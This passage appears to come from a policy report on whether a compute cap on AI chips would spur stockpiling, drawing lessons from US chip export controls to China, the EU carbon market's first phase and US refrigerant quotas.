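The time needed to get power varies most. In Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the utility Dominion warned in 2024 that big new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. But xAI got its first Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024, partly by generating electricity on site with gas turbines. By November 2026 the power supply was barely keeping up with the growth of AI data centres, according to an International Energy Agency report described in *AI data center power demand will double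 by 2030* (Morales, 2026). The 93 largest planned sites alone would have a capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

### If buyers already take every chip

These delays underlie the main objection to worrying about a rush. If buyers already take every chip the factories can make, the prospect of a quota can't increase production much in the short run. It can only raise prices and change who gets the chips.

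The market in 2026 largely fits that description. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent in the early months of the year. Anthropic, which needed computing power quickly, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved computing power from one AI developer to another without adding any.

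When chip supply is fixed, sellers also collect much of a quota's value. If every buyer expects an extra chip to bring $8,000 worth of quota, they could bid the price of a $30,000 chip up to $38,000. Nvidia would then collect the $8,000, and buyers would gain nothing by buying early. If Nvidia kept its price at $30,000 and rationed its chips, the gain would go to the buyers it chose to supply.

So the objection is right about the total number of chips. If the parties set the cap equal to total holdings, a rush in a sold-out market would barely raise the cap. But under a fixed cap, each party's quota depends on its share of the chips, and shares can change without any extra production.

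Suppose the same three parties hold 60, 30 and 10 chips, and factories make 30 more before the count. If the parties bought these in proportion to their holdings, B would get 9, and a cap of 100 would still be split 60, 30 and 10. If B outbids the others for all 30, the quotas become 46, 46 and 8. B gains 16 units of quota, just as it did when its purchase added to the world's stock, but it needed only 21 more chips than it would have bought anyway. Each of those 21 chips added about 0.77 units of quota, compared with 0.54 when B's purchase increased the total. In a sold-out market, then, each extra chip adds more to the buyer's quota, because it also keeps a rival's total down.

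For the same reason, a large holder has more to gain than the purchase condition suggests. A party with 90 per cent of all chips gains little from buying a newly made one, because adding to the total mostly dilutes its own claim. But if the chip would otherwise have gone to a rival, the total stays the same and the large holder gains as much as a small one would. The United States could divert chips from a rival without buying anything, by refusing export licences so that chips meant for China went to American buyers.

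Under a fixed cap, China would have a strong reason to race but little ability to do so, unless it turned to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China may still buy some Nvidia chips, but only under American rules. According to Epoch AI, a January 2026 rule caps exports of Nvidia's H200 to China at half of the chip's cumulative sales in the United States. That ceiling rises when American buyers buy more H200s, so Chinese buyers can't raise it by ordering early.

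### What buyers could still change

The objection depends on chips being the scarce item. If electricity is scarcer, factories might be able to deliver more chips than data centres can run, and buyers who care only about how many chips they hold could buy the surplus. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in for lack of powered buildings. The rise in rental prices doesn't show which is scarcer, because a shortage of either makes running chips expensive.

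A firm that lacks the electricity to run more chips normally has good reason to wait before buying them, since an idle chip earns nothing and loses value. A quota based on ownership would weaken that reason, because a chip in a warehouse would count as much as one in use. At the end of 2025, companies had sold 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents that probably had not yet been started up, which gives an idea of how much it could matter whether a quota counts owned chips or running ones.

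Buyers could also keep old chips that they would otherwise scrap. This would add little to the world total, because production has grown so fast. Going by Epoch AI's growth figures, chip companies had sold only about 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023. Even if all of those chips were still in service at the end of 2026, they would make up less than 4 per cent of the projected total. Old chips would matter more if negotiators counted chips instead of computing power, or if a party's stock was unusually old.

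Factories can also shift some production to AI chips. The companies that make memory for AI chips also supply makers of phones, cars and game consoles, and demand for AI chips drove up memory prices for all of them in 2025. Higher bids for AI chips could pull more memory and fabrication capacity away from other products. If that raised AI chip output in 2026 by 10 per cent, the projected world total at the end of the year would be about 6 per cent larger.

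How much buyers could speed up would therefore depend on how far in advance they learned the baseline date. The table is inferred from the lead times above and is not a forecast.

| Warning before the baseline date | What buyers could still change |
|---|---|
| Up to three months | Who receives finished chips, how many old chips stay in service, how many chips go into storage without power |
| Six months to a year | How much existing factory capacity goes to AI chips instead of other products |
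| One to two years | Packaging and memory capacity |
| Three years or more | Fabrication capacity |

Even with several years' warning, manufacturers might not build new plants to supply a rush. A plant that opens in 2029 needs customers well into the 2030s, and a compute cap would reduce demand for its chips as soon as it took effect. Suppliers who expected the cap would therefore have a reason to invest less, just when buyers seeking quotas wanted more chips. Buyers could overcome this by paying for capacity in advance, but that would raise the net cost of each chip.

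### Chinese purchases before US export controls

American export controls on China provide the best record of how chip buyers behave when they expect a restriction. None of these controls gave buyers a larger allowance for having bought more beforehand, so any buyers who rushed were stockpiling chips to use.

Chinese buyers had almost no chance to rush before the controls of 2022. On 26 August that year, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Wider controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment followed on 7 October. Nvidia then designed slower versions for China, the A800 and H800, which stayed just within the limits.

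By the next summer, buyers expected the US to ban those too. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and the other $4 billion for chips due in 2024. On 17 October the US announced controls covering the A800 and H800 that would take effect in 30 days, but a week later it applied them to Nvidia immediately. According to the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia had been trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early and might now have to cancel up to $5 billion of them. The rush probably brought the companies most of the chips due in 2023 but few of those due in 2024.

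Chinese companies also rushed to buy the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China. The Information reported that they ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. In April the US began requiring a licence to export it. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. Deliveries were thus less than a third of the reported orders. Some of the demand was unrelated to the expected controls, because the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in January had led many Chinese firms to run its models on their own chips.

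ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped. The H20 has plenty of fast memory, so it runs finished AI models well, but its peak speed is only about 15 per cent of an H100's. All 1.5 million would count as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At most prices, the H20 would have been a poor choice for a buyer interested only in its quota. Chinese companies bought it because it was useful and was the best Nvidia chip they could legally get.

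Chinese firms also stockpiled components. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying high-bandwidth memory from Samsung since early that year because they expected new controls. It also reported that China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from such memory in the first half of the year. The US restricted these sales in December. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had built up 13 million memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips. A quota based on chip holdings would not count memory until it was built into chips, so stockpiling it would make sense only for a buyer who expected to keep producing chips after the restriction began.

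Purchases of chipmaking equipment are harder to interpret. The Dutch government announced in March 2023 that it would restrict exports of some advanced lithography machines, and the rules took effect on 1 September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of that year to 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling orders from 2022 or earlier, which it could now deliver because other customers had postponed theirs. Chinese demand also stayed high long afterwards. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* puts the combined Chinese revenue of the three largest American toolmakers at nearly $19 billion in their 2025 financial years. China was expanding its chip industry throughout this period, so only part of the jump in 2023 can have come from fear of the rules.

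Buyers rushed to order chips when they had months of warning about export controls, but suppliers could deliver only part of what they ordered. Buyers would probably have much more warning of a compute cap. A government can impose an export control overnight, whereas an international agreement on a cap would take months or years to negotiate, much of it in public.

### Country caps, remote access and building permits

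The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, came closer to limiting computing power country by country than any earlier government measure. It exempted 18 close allies but capped exports of advanced AI chips to most other countries. The standard cap was about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 to 2027, though a country could double it by signing an agreement with Washington. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Until then they could keep shipping under the older rules, which required no licence for countries such as India, Malaysia and Poland. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

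Buyers in the capped countries thus had four months to get chips in before the limits applied. Nvidia's worldwide sales show no obvious surge. Its data-centre revenue grew by 10 per cent in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, after 16 per cent in the quarter before, as one would expect if Nvidia was already selling everything it could make. But more chips could have gone to the capped countries without raising worldwide revenue, and revenue reflects deliveries, not new orders, so these figures can't rule out a rush by particular buyers. Any such rush would have been to stockpile chips for use, since earlier purchases did not raise a country's cap.

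Chinese companies could not import some Nvidia chips but had been renting them abroad. The American rule of 19 November 2026 on remote access closed this other route. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The government put the rule into effect the day it issued it, so nobody had a fixed period in which to buy ahead of it.

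The reported reaction was the opposite of a rush. Two weeks later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relayed reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that the server makers Dell and Supermicro could not fill existing orders there. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Nanos and colleagues link the shipment halt to the risk that servers would end up in China illegally, so the new rule may not be the only cause.

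The reaction still helps show how restrictions affect the cost of buying early. Chips that operators in Malaysia bought for Chinese customers lost much of their use when those customers became hard to serve, and several operators in that position would be trying to sell at once. Someone who bought chips to get a larger quota could face the same problem if the agreement limited where the chips could run or who could use them.

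Moratoria on new data centres could produce a rush for building permits instead of chips. Several American local governments adopted or considered such moratoria in 2026, usually to allow time to study the effects on electricity, water and land. It is an open question whether developers rushed to apply before the moratoria took effect. Their incentive to do so depends on local law. In some states a complete application protects a project from later rule changes, while in others the developer needs a permit and must have started substantial work. Where an application is enough, filing early costs little, so developers could apply for sites they might never build on. Comparing the number of applications filed between the first public notice of a moratorium and the vote with the number in earlier months would help show whether developers rushed.

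Here too, the motive would be to stockpile permits for use. A developer that files early secures the right to build at a particular site, but its earlier projects do not entitle it to a larger share of future permits. Early filing could still affect a later compute quota, because developers that already have permits could start running chips sooner than their rivals.

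## What went wrong with baselines in the EU carbon market's first phase?

The European Union's carbon market rewarded past use, unlike the American chip controls. In its first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave power stations and factories free allowances to emit carbon dioxide (CO₂), mostly in proportion to what each had emitted a few years earlier. The plants needed fewer allowances than they received, and their price collapsed. Firms had an obvious reason to inflate their baselines, and some probably did so by overstating their past emissions, but there is no good evidence that they burned extra fuel for this purpose.

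### How governments set the quotas

The EU Emissions Trading System opened in January 2005. It covered about 11,500 sites, such as power stations, refineries, steelworks and paper mills, which together produced nearly 45 per cent of the EU's CO₂. Each allowance permitted one tonne of CO₂. After each year, a site had to hand in enough allowances to cover its emissions. It could buy more from other sites if it was short and sell any it had left over.

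Each of the 25 member states set its own cap in a national allocation plan, which also divided the allowances among its plants. The EU adopted the law creating the market only in October 2003, and they had until March 2004 to submit their plans. The law required governments to give away at least 95 per cent of the allowances.

*The Allocation of European Union Allowances* (Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman, 2006) examines how ten of the governments went about this. Perhaps the biggest problem was a lack of data on individual plants. Governments could work out national CO₂ emissions from fuel statistics, but not how much each plant had emitted. Most also had no legal power to demand the figures, and the deadline was close, so they relied heavily on what firms volunteered. Firms cooperated because a plant without data would get no allowances. Where a government already had some plant data, the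 new submissions could differ from it by as much as 20 per cent. Only Denmark, which already ran a CO₂ trading scheme, avoided the problem.

A typical government then forecast what its plants would emit in 2005 to 2007 and set a national total close to that forecast. It divided the total among industries, using a growth forecast for each. Each plant got a share of its industry's allowances equal to its share of the industry's baseline emissions. If an industry had emitted 10 million tonnes a year in the baseline period and the government expected it to need 11 million, a plant responsible for a tenth of the baseline would get 1.1 million allowances a year. The plant could get more by reporting a higher baseline or by persuading the government to expect faster growth in its industry.

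Firms lobbied for both. Each group of plants wanted a growth rate that suited its own products, and the number of industry categories in the British plan rose from 14 to 52. Governments that expected a shortage of allowances usually made power stations bear it, which had no competitors outside the EU and could switch from coal to gas. Other industries generally got as many allowances as the government thought they would need.

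### The surplus and the price

The first audited emissions figures came out in the spring of 2006. According to *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006), governments had allocated enough allowances to cover 2,087.9 million tonnes of emissions in 2005, but plants emitted only 2,006.6 million. That left a surplus of 81.3 million allowances, or 3.9 per cent. Countries differed widely. Lithuanian plants had 51 per cent of their allowances left over, while British plants emitted 18 per cent more than their allowances covered.

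Later counts changed the total only a little. *Stringency and Distribution in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (Kettner, Köppl and colleagues, 2007) used data from January 2007 and found a surplus of 4.6 per cent for 2005. *Over-allocation or abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) put it at about 3 per cent for 2005 and 2006 together. These figures leave out allowances that governments held back for new plants and auctions. Including a year's share of those raises the 2005 surplus to about 8 per cent.

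The market price had not reflected a surplus. On Monday 24 April 2006, an allowance cost €29.20. The next day, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7 and 15 per cent less than their allocations, and the price fell by about 10 per cent. France and the Belgian region of Wallonia then reported surpluses, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. By Friday the price was €13.35, down 54 per cent in four days.

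Traders had known the number of allowances since mid-2005, so they must have misjudged emissions, either overestimating what plants would emit without a carbon price or underestimating how much plants would cut because of it. Large firms may also have kept the price up. Hintermann (2015) found that the ten largest electricity companies held more allowances than they needed, in a pattern consistent with price manipulation. Neither speculation nor caution about future emissions could explain those holdings.

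The price stayed near €15 until late September 2006 and then sank. By the end of 2007 an allowance cost a few cents, while allowances for the second phase, which began in 2008 and had a tighter cap, were trading above €20. Plants could carry spare allowances from year to year within the first phase, but practically none into the second. A plant that ran short faced a penalty of €40 a tonne, so a first-phase allowance kept some value as long as the whole market might run short. Once traders were confident that it would not, a leftover allowance was almost worthless.

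A firm with an inflated baseline could still have made money despite the surplus of allowances, provided that it sold before the audited figures came out. *The EU Emissions Trading System and Climate Policy towards 2050* (Egenhofer, Alessi and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate that gains of more than €10 billion were available because the price stayed well above zero despite the surplus.

### A test for over-allocation

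The surplus does not by itself show over-allocation, because plants may have cut their emissions in response to the cap. A plant that can cut emissions cheaply should do so and sell its spare allowances. Mild weather or weak sales can also leave a plant with a surplus that no government could have foreseen. Kettner and colleagues avoided the word "over-allocation" for this reason.

Ellerman and Buchner proposed a test based on how surpluses and shortages are spread across plants. For each country, they add up the surpluses of plants that had allowances to spare and, separately, the shortages of plants that ran short. The difference between the two sums is the country's net position. They divide a net surplus by the sum of the surpluses, or a net shortage by the sum of the shortages. The resulting net ratio runs from −1, when every plant is short, to +1, when every plant has a surplus.

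In Germany, for example, some plants had surpluses totalling 46.2 million tonnes and others had shortages totalling 25.3 million. Dividing the net surplus of 20.9 million by 46.2 million gives a ratio of +0.45. Ordinary differences between plants should produce a mixture like this, but when almost every plant has allowances to spare, the government probably issued too many.

| Country | Allocated in 2005 (million tonnes) | Emitted in 2005 (million tonnes) | Surplus as share of allocation | Net ratio |
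|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | 51% | +1.00 |
| Denmark | 37.3 | 26.5 | 29% | +0.99 |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | 13% | +0.98 |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | 13% | +0.82 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | 4% | +0.45 |
| Italy | 215.8 | 225.3 | −4% | −0.34 |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −18% | −0.72 |

Ellerman and Buchner treated a ratio above +0.6 as a sign of over-allocation, though they admitted that any threshold is a matter of judgement. Eleven countries, which had issued 71 per cent of all allowances, fell below it. The other twelve had issued 29 per cent, but their plants needed only about 24 per cent of the EU total. The difference of 5 per cent, about 100 million allowances, is the upper estimate of over-allocation in 2005. It assumes that none of the surplus in those twelve countries came from real cuts in emissions or from unusual conditions that year.

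Denmark shows how the test can mislead. Its ratio is almost +1, but it issued 40 per cent of its three-year total in 2005. If it had issued a third each year, its surplus would have been about 15 per cent, not 29. Danish emissions also depend on rainfall in Norway and Sweden, because Danish coal plants export more electricity when reservoirs there are low. A wet year can leave nearly all of those plants with spare allowances. So a high ratio rules out random differences between plants as the explanation, but not a change that affects them all.

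A more direct approach is to estimate what plants would have emitted without a carbon market. Ellerman and Buchner started from the baseline figures that governments had collected, which came to 2,078 million tonnes a year and reflected conditions around 2002. They adjusted this total for economic growth and the usual improvement in efficiency, and estimated that plants would have emitted 2,150 million tonnes in 2005. On that estimate, governments issued fewer allowances than plants would have needed overall, and plants cut emissions by about 144 million tonnes.

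But the estimate depends on the baseline. If the true baseline was 6.4 per cent lower, emissions without the market would have been only 2,014 million tonnes. The estimated cut in emissions would then almost disappear, and the allocation would exceed what plants would have needed without any cuts by about 74 million tonnes. Ellerman and Buchner thought so large a bias unlikely. They judged that plants had cut emissions by between 50 and 200 million tonnes, which would account for more than half of the surplus and perhaps all of it.

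Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, used a statistical model of past industrial emissions to estimate what each country would have emitted without the market. Over all three years, they found over-allocation of about 280 million allowances and emission cuts of 247 million tonnes. That over-allocation is about 93 million allowances a year, close to Ellerman and Buchner's upper estimate for 2005. Both studies suggest that some governments issued too many allowances and that plants also reduced their emissions.

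### Biased reports and generous forecasts

Three things could have made the allocations too large. Firms could have overstated their past emissions, governments could have forecast too much growth, or plants could have emitted more during the baseline years to win allowances. Only the last would have required plants to change how they operated before the market opened.

Firms probably overstated their emissions somewhat, but the amount is unknown. They submitted the figures in a hurry, knew that their allowances depended on them and, as Ellerman and Buchner note, had a reason to choose the higher figure when in doubt. But officials checked the submissions against other records where they could, and firms did not want competitors to get away with inflated claims. Errors were probably larger in Eastern Europe, where old data were especially poor. Ellerman and Buchner knew of no study that had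 proved a systematic bias, and the 20 per cent discrepancies that Buchner and colleagues mention could have been in either direction.

The evidence of generous forecasts is better. Of the ten governments that Buchner and colleagues studied, five set totals 3 to 13 per cent above recent emissions: Poland, the Czech Republic, Sweden, Spain and Denmark. Spain ended 2005 with a shortage of 6 per cent, so its extra allowances were not excessive. The other four ended with surpluses of 13 to 29 per cent. Britain set its total about 10 per cent below recent emissions and ended with the largest shortage of any country.

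Governments also had a motive to forecast generously. Egenhofer and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom", in which industries pressed their governments for at least as many allowances as competitors elsewhere in the EU were getting. The surpluses appeared in the industries that governments had tried to protect from foreign competition. Sartor, Lecourt and Palliere (2013) report that, outside power generation, average allocations in the first phase ranged from 104 per cent of actual emissions for cement to 120 per cent for pulp and paper. Power stations as a group were about 3 per cent short of allowances in 2005. A policy of giving industry all it might need and power stations the rest would explain that pattern, while overstated baselines alone would not.

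### Did plants emit more to win allowances?

Costello and Grainger's model predicts that firms will emit more when they expect grandfathering, and they mention the EU market as a possible example. They write that the EU announced the policy in 2001 and based allowances on emissions from 2001 to 2004, which "may have induced firms to emit more". They call the example anecdotal and offer no measurements.

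Their dates are also too late for most countries. Ellerman and Buchner, who worked from the national plans, found that governments generally used averages of recent years ending in 2003, the last year with available data. Germany and Spain averaged three years, while Britain's average went back to 1998, but the Czech Republic let some plants use 2004. Firms therefore had some time after the 2001 announcement to raise their baselines, but usually no more than about two years.

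Emitting more to raise a baseline would also have been a poor bet. With a three-year baseline, one extra tonne in one year raises a plant's average by a third of a tonne, so the plant gets an extra third of an allowance in each of the phase's three years, or one allowance in total. With a six-year baseline, it gets half an allowance in total. At €15, near the top of the range analysts first predicted, the extra tonne would earn at most €15 or €7.50, before subtracting the cost of the fuel. And in 2002 a firm could not be sure that the market would open or which years would count. Germany had wanted to use 1990 as the base year and gave up only because the plant data no longer existed. In 2004, a firm could instead overstate a doubtful figure at no cost and with none of this uncertainty.

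An unusual rule made the incentive stronger in some countries. Denmark and the Czech Republic let a plant use its most recent year instead of the average if that year was higher, and Spain did the same with the average of the two most recent years. Where a single year set the quota, emitting an extra tonne that year could bring a plant one more allowance in each of the phase's three years. For Czech plants that could use 2004, that year came after the EU had passed the law. If any plants burned extra fuel to get first-phase allowances, it was most likely these. The Czech Republic's 15 per cent surplus does not show that they did, since generous forecasts would produce the same result.

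Anderson and Di Maria come closest to finding such behaviour. They estimate that emissions in some countries and years were higher than they would have been without the market. They put the total excess at about 73 million tonnes, or a little over 1 per cent of all emissions in the phase. They call this "emissions inflation" and suggest that uncertainty about future rules may have caused it, since a firm might emit more if it thought a later phase would reward higher emissions.

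The estimate cannot explain the first-phase surplus, however, because it covers 2005 to 2007, when governments had already set the quotas for that phase. It is also sensitive to the method. An earlier working paper with the same title, Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), put emissions inflation at 119 million tonnes and cuts at 107 million, so the market appeared to have raised emissions by 12 million tonnes. The published figures imply a net cut of 174 million tonnes. The model also treats any emissions above its prediction as inflation, so a cold winter or an unexpectedly busy year could look the same as a deliberate attempt to win allowances.

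No study of the first phase appears to have shown that plants deliberately emitted more to raise their quotas. Researchers would find such a response hard to detect, because few countries had reliable data on individual plants for the baseline years. The EU market is therefore good evidence that governments over-allocate when they rely on forecasts and unaudited reports, but very weak evidence for the kind of race Costello and Grainger describe.

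### How the Commission corrected the plans

The European Commission, the EU's executive, could reject national plans, and it used this power to demand smaller totals. According to Ellerman and Buchner, it cut the first-phase plans by 290 million allowances. That is about 97 million a year, roughly equal to their upper estimate of the over-allocation that remained. The Commission could not have removed all of the excess with much confidence, because governments had set the caps without audited emissions data (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026).

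The Commission also stopped governments from changing a plant's allocation during a phase in response to what the plant did. A plant would have less reason to cut its emissions if the government could then take back its spare allowances. But the rule also prevented governments from reclaiming the surplus once it appeared in the audited figures.

Governments again asked for too many allowances in the second phase, from 2008 to 2012. *An Early Assessment of National Allocation Plans for Phase 2* (Rogge, Schleich and Betz, 2006) found that 18 submitted or draft plans cut total allowances by only about 3 per cent from the first phase. The newer member states proposed over 20 per cent more allowances than their projected emissions. *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II* (Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues, 2006) estimated a 15 per cent chance that emissions would stay below the proposed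 caps even if allowances cost nothing.

This time the Commission had audited emissions for 2005. It adjusted each country's figure for expected economic growth and for the trend in emissions per unit of output, then cut any plan that exceeded the result. This reduced the proposed totals by about a tenth. Poland and Estonia won court rulings against their cuts in 2009, but Egenhofer and colleagues judge that the Commission's position survived in the end.

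For the division among plants, however, the Commission wanted second-phase quotas to depend on data from before 2005, according to *The Ten-Year Rule* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2005). This was meant to leave firms no reason to change their behaviour to get more allowances. Using recent data for the total and older data for the shares makes sense. A plant that emits more in 2005 may slightly raise the national total, but if its share is fixed, most of the increase goes to other plants. It would keep much more of the gain if its own 2005 emissions decided its share.

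Governments did not follow this advice completely. Germany used emissions from 2000 to 2005, so the market's first year counted towards the next quota. Rogge and colleagues found that most governments kept their first-phase methods unless the Commission had ruled against them. From 2013, the EU replaced the national totals with a single cap. It also made most power companies buy their allowances. Industry still got free allowances, but the EU based them on the emissions of the most efficient plants, so a plant no longer got more for having polluted more per unit of output.

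### What carries over to chips

The EU's experience suggests that parties to a compute cap would be more likely to exaggerate their holdings than to buy chips just to raise their quotas. In the three-party example, B could have raised its quota from 30 to 46 units by declaring the 30 extra units instead of buying them. It would then be allowed to buy 16 real units later, while A would have to switch off 14. Holdings would therefore need to be audited before quotas are set, whereas the EU's audited figures came a year after its quotas.

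Generous forecasts could also weaken a compute cap. A quota based strictly on holdings needs no forecast, but governments would probably ask for extra room for data centres under construction, much as all 25 EU governments reserved free allowances for new plants. The parties to an AI agreement might find such requests harder to resist than the Commission did, because EU law gave the Commission the power to cut national plans, and the United States and China have no comparable authority above them.

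A surplus would probably disappear much faster than it did in Europe. Without a carbon market, EU emissions would have grown by only 1 or 2 per cent a year, so an error of a few per cent was enough to remove the shortage of allowances for the whole phase. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, holdings would outgrow an excess of 4 per cent in about two weeks, and one as large as Lithuania's in about nine months. Exaggerated declarations would therefore weaken the cap less than in Europe, but they could still give some parties a larger share of it for years.

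Rapid growth also makes the EU's method of averaging several years harder to copy. European emissions changed so slowly that a three-year average was close to the current level. World chip totals at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025 average less than 10 million H100-equivalents, but companies had sold 20 million by the end of 2025. A chip bought in the final year would add only a third of a chip to its owner's average, which would weaken the incentive to rush. But parties that were still catching up would have good reason to reject such an average.

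## What did refrigerant makers and importers do before their quotas were set?

American companies more than doubled their imports of one family of refrigerants in 2021, the last year they needed no permit. Some probably hoped for a larger quota, but the stronger motive was probably to store the gas and sell it later at a profit. Refrigerant makers in China had a better reason to inflate their baselines, because they knew years in advance which years would count toward them.

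### How the United States divided its cap

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are synthetic gases used for cooling in refrigerators and air conditioners, and also in foams, aerosols and fire extinguishers. They replaced chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so regulators count them in tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. One tonne of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant in cars, counts as 1,430 tonnes of CO₂.

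In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which cuts American production and consumption of HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports, so imported gas counts as consumed even if it goes into storage. Since January 2022 companies have needed allowances to make or import HFCs. In 2022 and 2023 the cap was 90 per cent of a reference level. It fell to 60 per cent in 2024 and will fall to 30 per cent in 2029.

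Congress wrote the formula for the reference level into the Act. The level is average HFC consumption in 2011 to 2013, plus small fractions of the country's 1989 consumption of two older groups of refrigerants, so nothing companies did after 2013 could raise it. As in the fixed-cap version of the three-party example, a company could gain only by increasing its share at the others' expense.

Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decide how to divide the quotas among companies. Companies had good reason to expect quotas based on past market share, known as grandfathering, because EPA had divided the caps on earlier refrigerants that way. In *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Pan (2025) later concluded for a federal appeals court that Congress had meant EPA to follow that model. But companies could not know which years EPA would count.

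In its first rule, EPA set each company's share of allowances by dividing the average of its three highest years between 2011 and 2019 by the sum of all companies' averages. Suppose a company's average was 10 million tonnes and all the averages added up to 400 million. The company would get 2.5 per cent of the allowances, or about 4.5 million under the 2024 consumption cap of about 181.5 million tonnes, leaving aside a small number that EPA reserves for uses such as medical inhalers. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2023) kept this method for 2024 to 2028.

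| Date | Step | Years that would decide a company's share |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | AIM Act becomes law | Not stated |
| May 2021 | EPA proposes a rule for 2022 and 2023 | Best single year in 2017–2019 |
| October 2021 | EPA publishes the final rule for 2022 and 2023 | Best three years in 2011–2019, with later quotas left open |
| November 2022 | EPA proposes a rule for 2024 to 2028 | The same, but EPA asks whether to add 2020 and 2021 |
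| July 2023 | EPA publishes the final rule for 2024 to 2028 | Best three years in 2011–2019 |

EPA also had much better data than European governments had when they set up their carbon market. Larger HFC producers and importers had been reporting to a greenhouse gas programme for years before EPA used their figures to set quotas. Some errors remained. One company told EPA it had reported far more than it had imported, according to IGas Holdings (2024), a refrigerant importer that sued EPA over its quotas. But corrections and EPA's own review lowered the national reference level by only about 0.4 per cent, from 303.9 to 302.5 million tonnes.

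### The import surge of 2021

The companies' reports to the greenhouse gas programme, which IGas Holdings reproduced in its court brief, show a sharp break in 2021.

| Million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American production | 234 | 234 | 228 | 188 |
| Imports | 148 | 148 | 144 | 309 |
| Exports | 76 | 68 | 63 | 36 |
| Net supply | 306 | 314 | 309 | 461 |

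Imports rose by about 115 per cent from 2020 to 2021. IGas Holdings wrote in its brief that they rose "by 215 percent", but the brief's table shows that 2021 imports were about 215 per cent of the 2020 level. Net supply, which is nearly the same as consumption under the Act, rose by about 50 per cent. Exports fell by more than 40 per cent, which also kept more gas in the country. American production fell too, so the rush consisted of buying abroad rather than producing more at home.

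EPA found that five companies accounted for about 97 per cent of the net increase in HFC imports, and that fourteen companies at least doubled their imports. Several companies with little or no history in the trade imported HFCs, or tried to, for the first time in 2021. Others returned after apparently leaving the market.

Ordinary demand is unlikely to explain the whole jump in imports in 2021, though some importers told EPA that they were only meeting growing demand from firms that repair air conditioners. Imports had barely fallen in 2020, so there was little lost trade to make up, and from 2016 to 2019 they never grew by more than about 20 per cent in a year. They rose by 67 per cent in 2015, so large jumps could happen without an American quota law. But the 2021 increase of 165 million tonnes was nearly four times as large in absolute terms, and it came just before the permit requirement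 began.

### Larger shares or gas to sell?

EPA suspected two motives for the surge in HFC imports. HFCs keep well in storage, so a company could import them in 2021 and sell them after the cap took effect without using an allowance. EPA also thought that some companies imported more than their business needed, "gambling" that the agency would again base quotas on past activity. It did not estimate how much of the surge each motive explained.

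Given the timing, importing more in 2021 to win a larger quota seems a poor bet. EPA had to set the 2022 quotas by 1 October 2021, before full-year figures for 2021 existed. From May, companies also knew that the agency proposed to base quotas on 2017 to 2019. Imports in 2021 could therefore help mainly with quotas for 2024 onwards, under a rule that EPA had not yet written.

The possible reward was also modest for an established company. Suppose that EPA had included 2021, that it was one of a company's three best years, and that all companies' averages again added up to 400 million tonnes. An extra tonne imported in 2021 would raise the company's average by a third of a tonne and bring it about 0.15 tonnes of allowances a year from 2024 to 2028, or about 0.75 tonnes in all. The company could also store that tonne and sell it later without an allowance, whatever EPA decided. If the company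 saw a one-in-four chance that 2021 would count, the expected gain in allowances was about 0.19 tonnes, compared with a full tonne of sales from storage.

Newcomers had more to gain from the gamble. EPA averaged only the years in which a company had been active, so a newcomer's single year would have counted in full. Under the same assumptions, an extra tonne would have brought a newcomer about 2.3 tonnes of allowances over the five years, or an expected gain of just under 0.6 tonnes given a one-in-four chance. That is still less than the certain benefit of storage, but a company could get both benefits from the same gas.

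These figures are illustrative and leave out changes in the price of allowances. They still suggest that much of the surge would have made sense as stockpiling for later use, even if every company's quota had already been settled. Companies' later behaviour is consistent with this. One importer told EPA that it was still drawing down large inventories built up before the phasedown, and IGas Holdings wrote that suppliers like itself were using existing stock to soften the effect of the cap.

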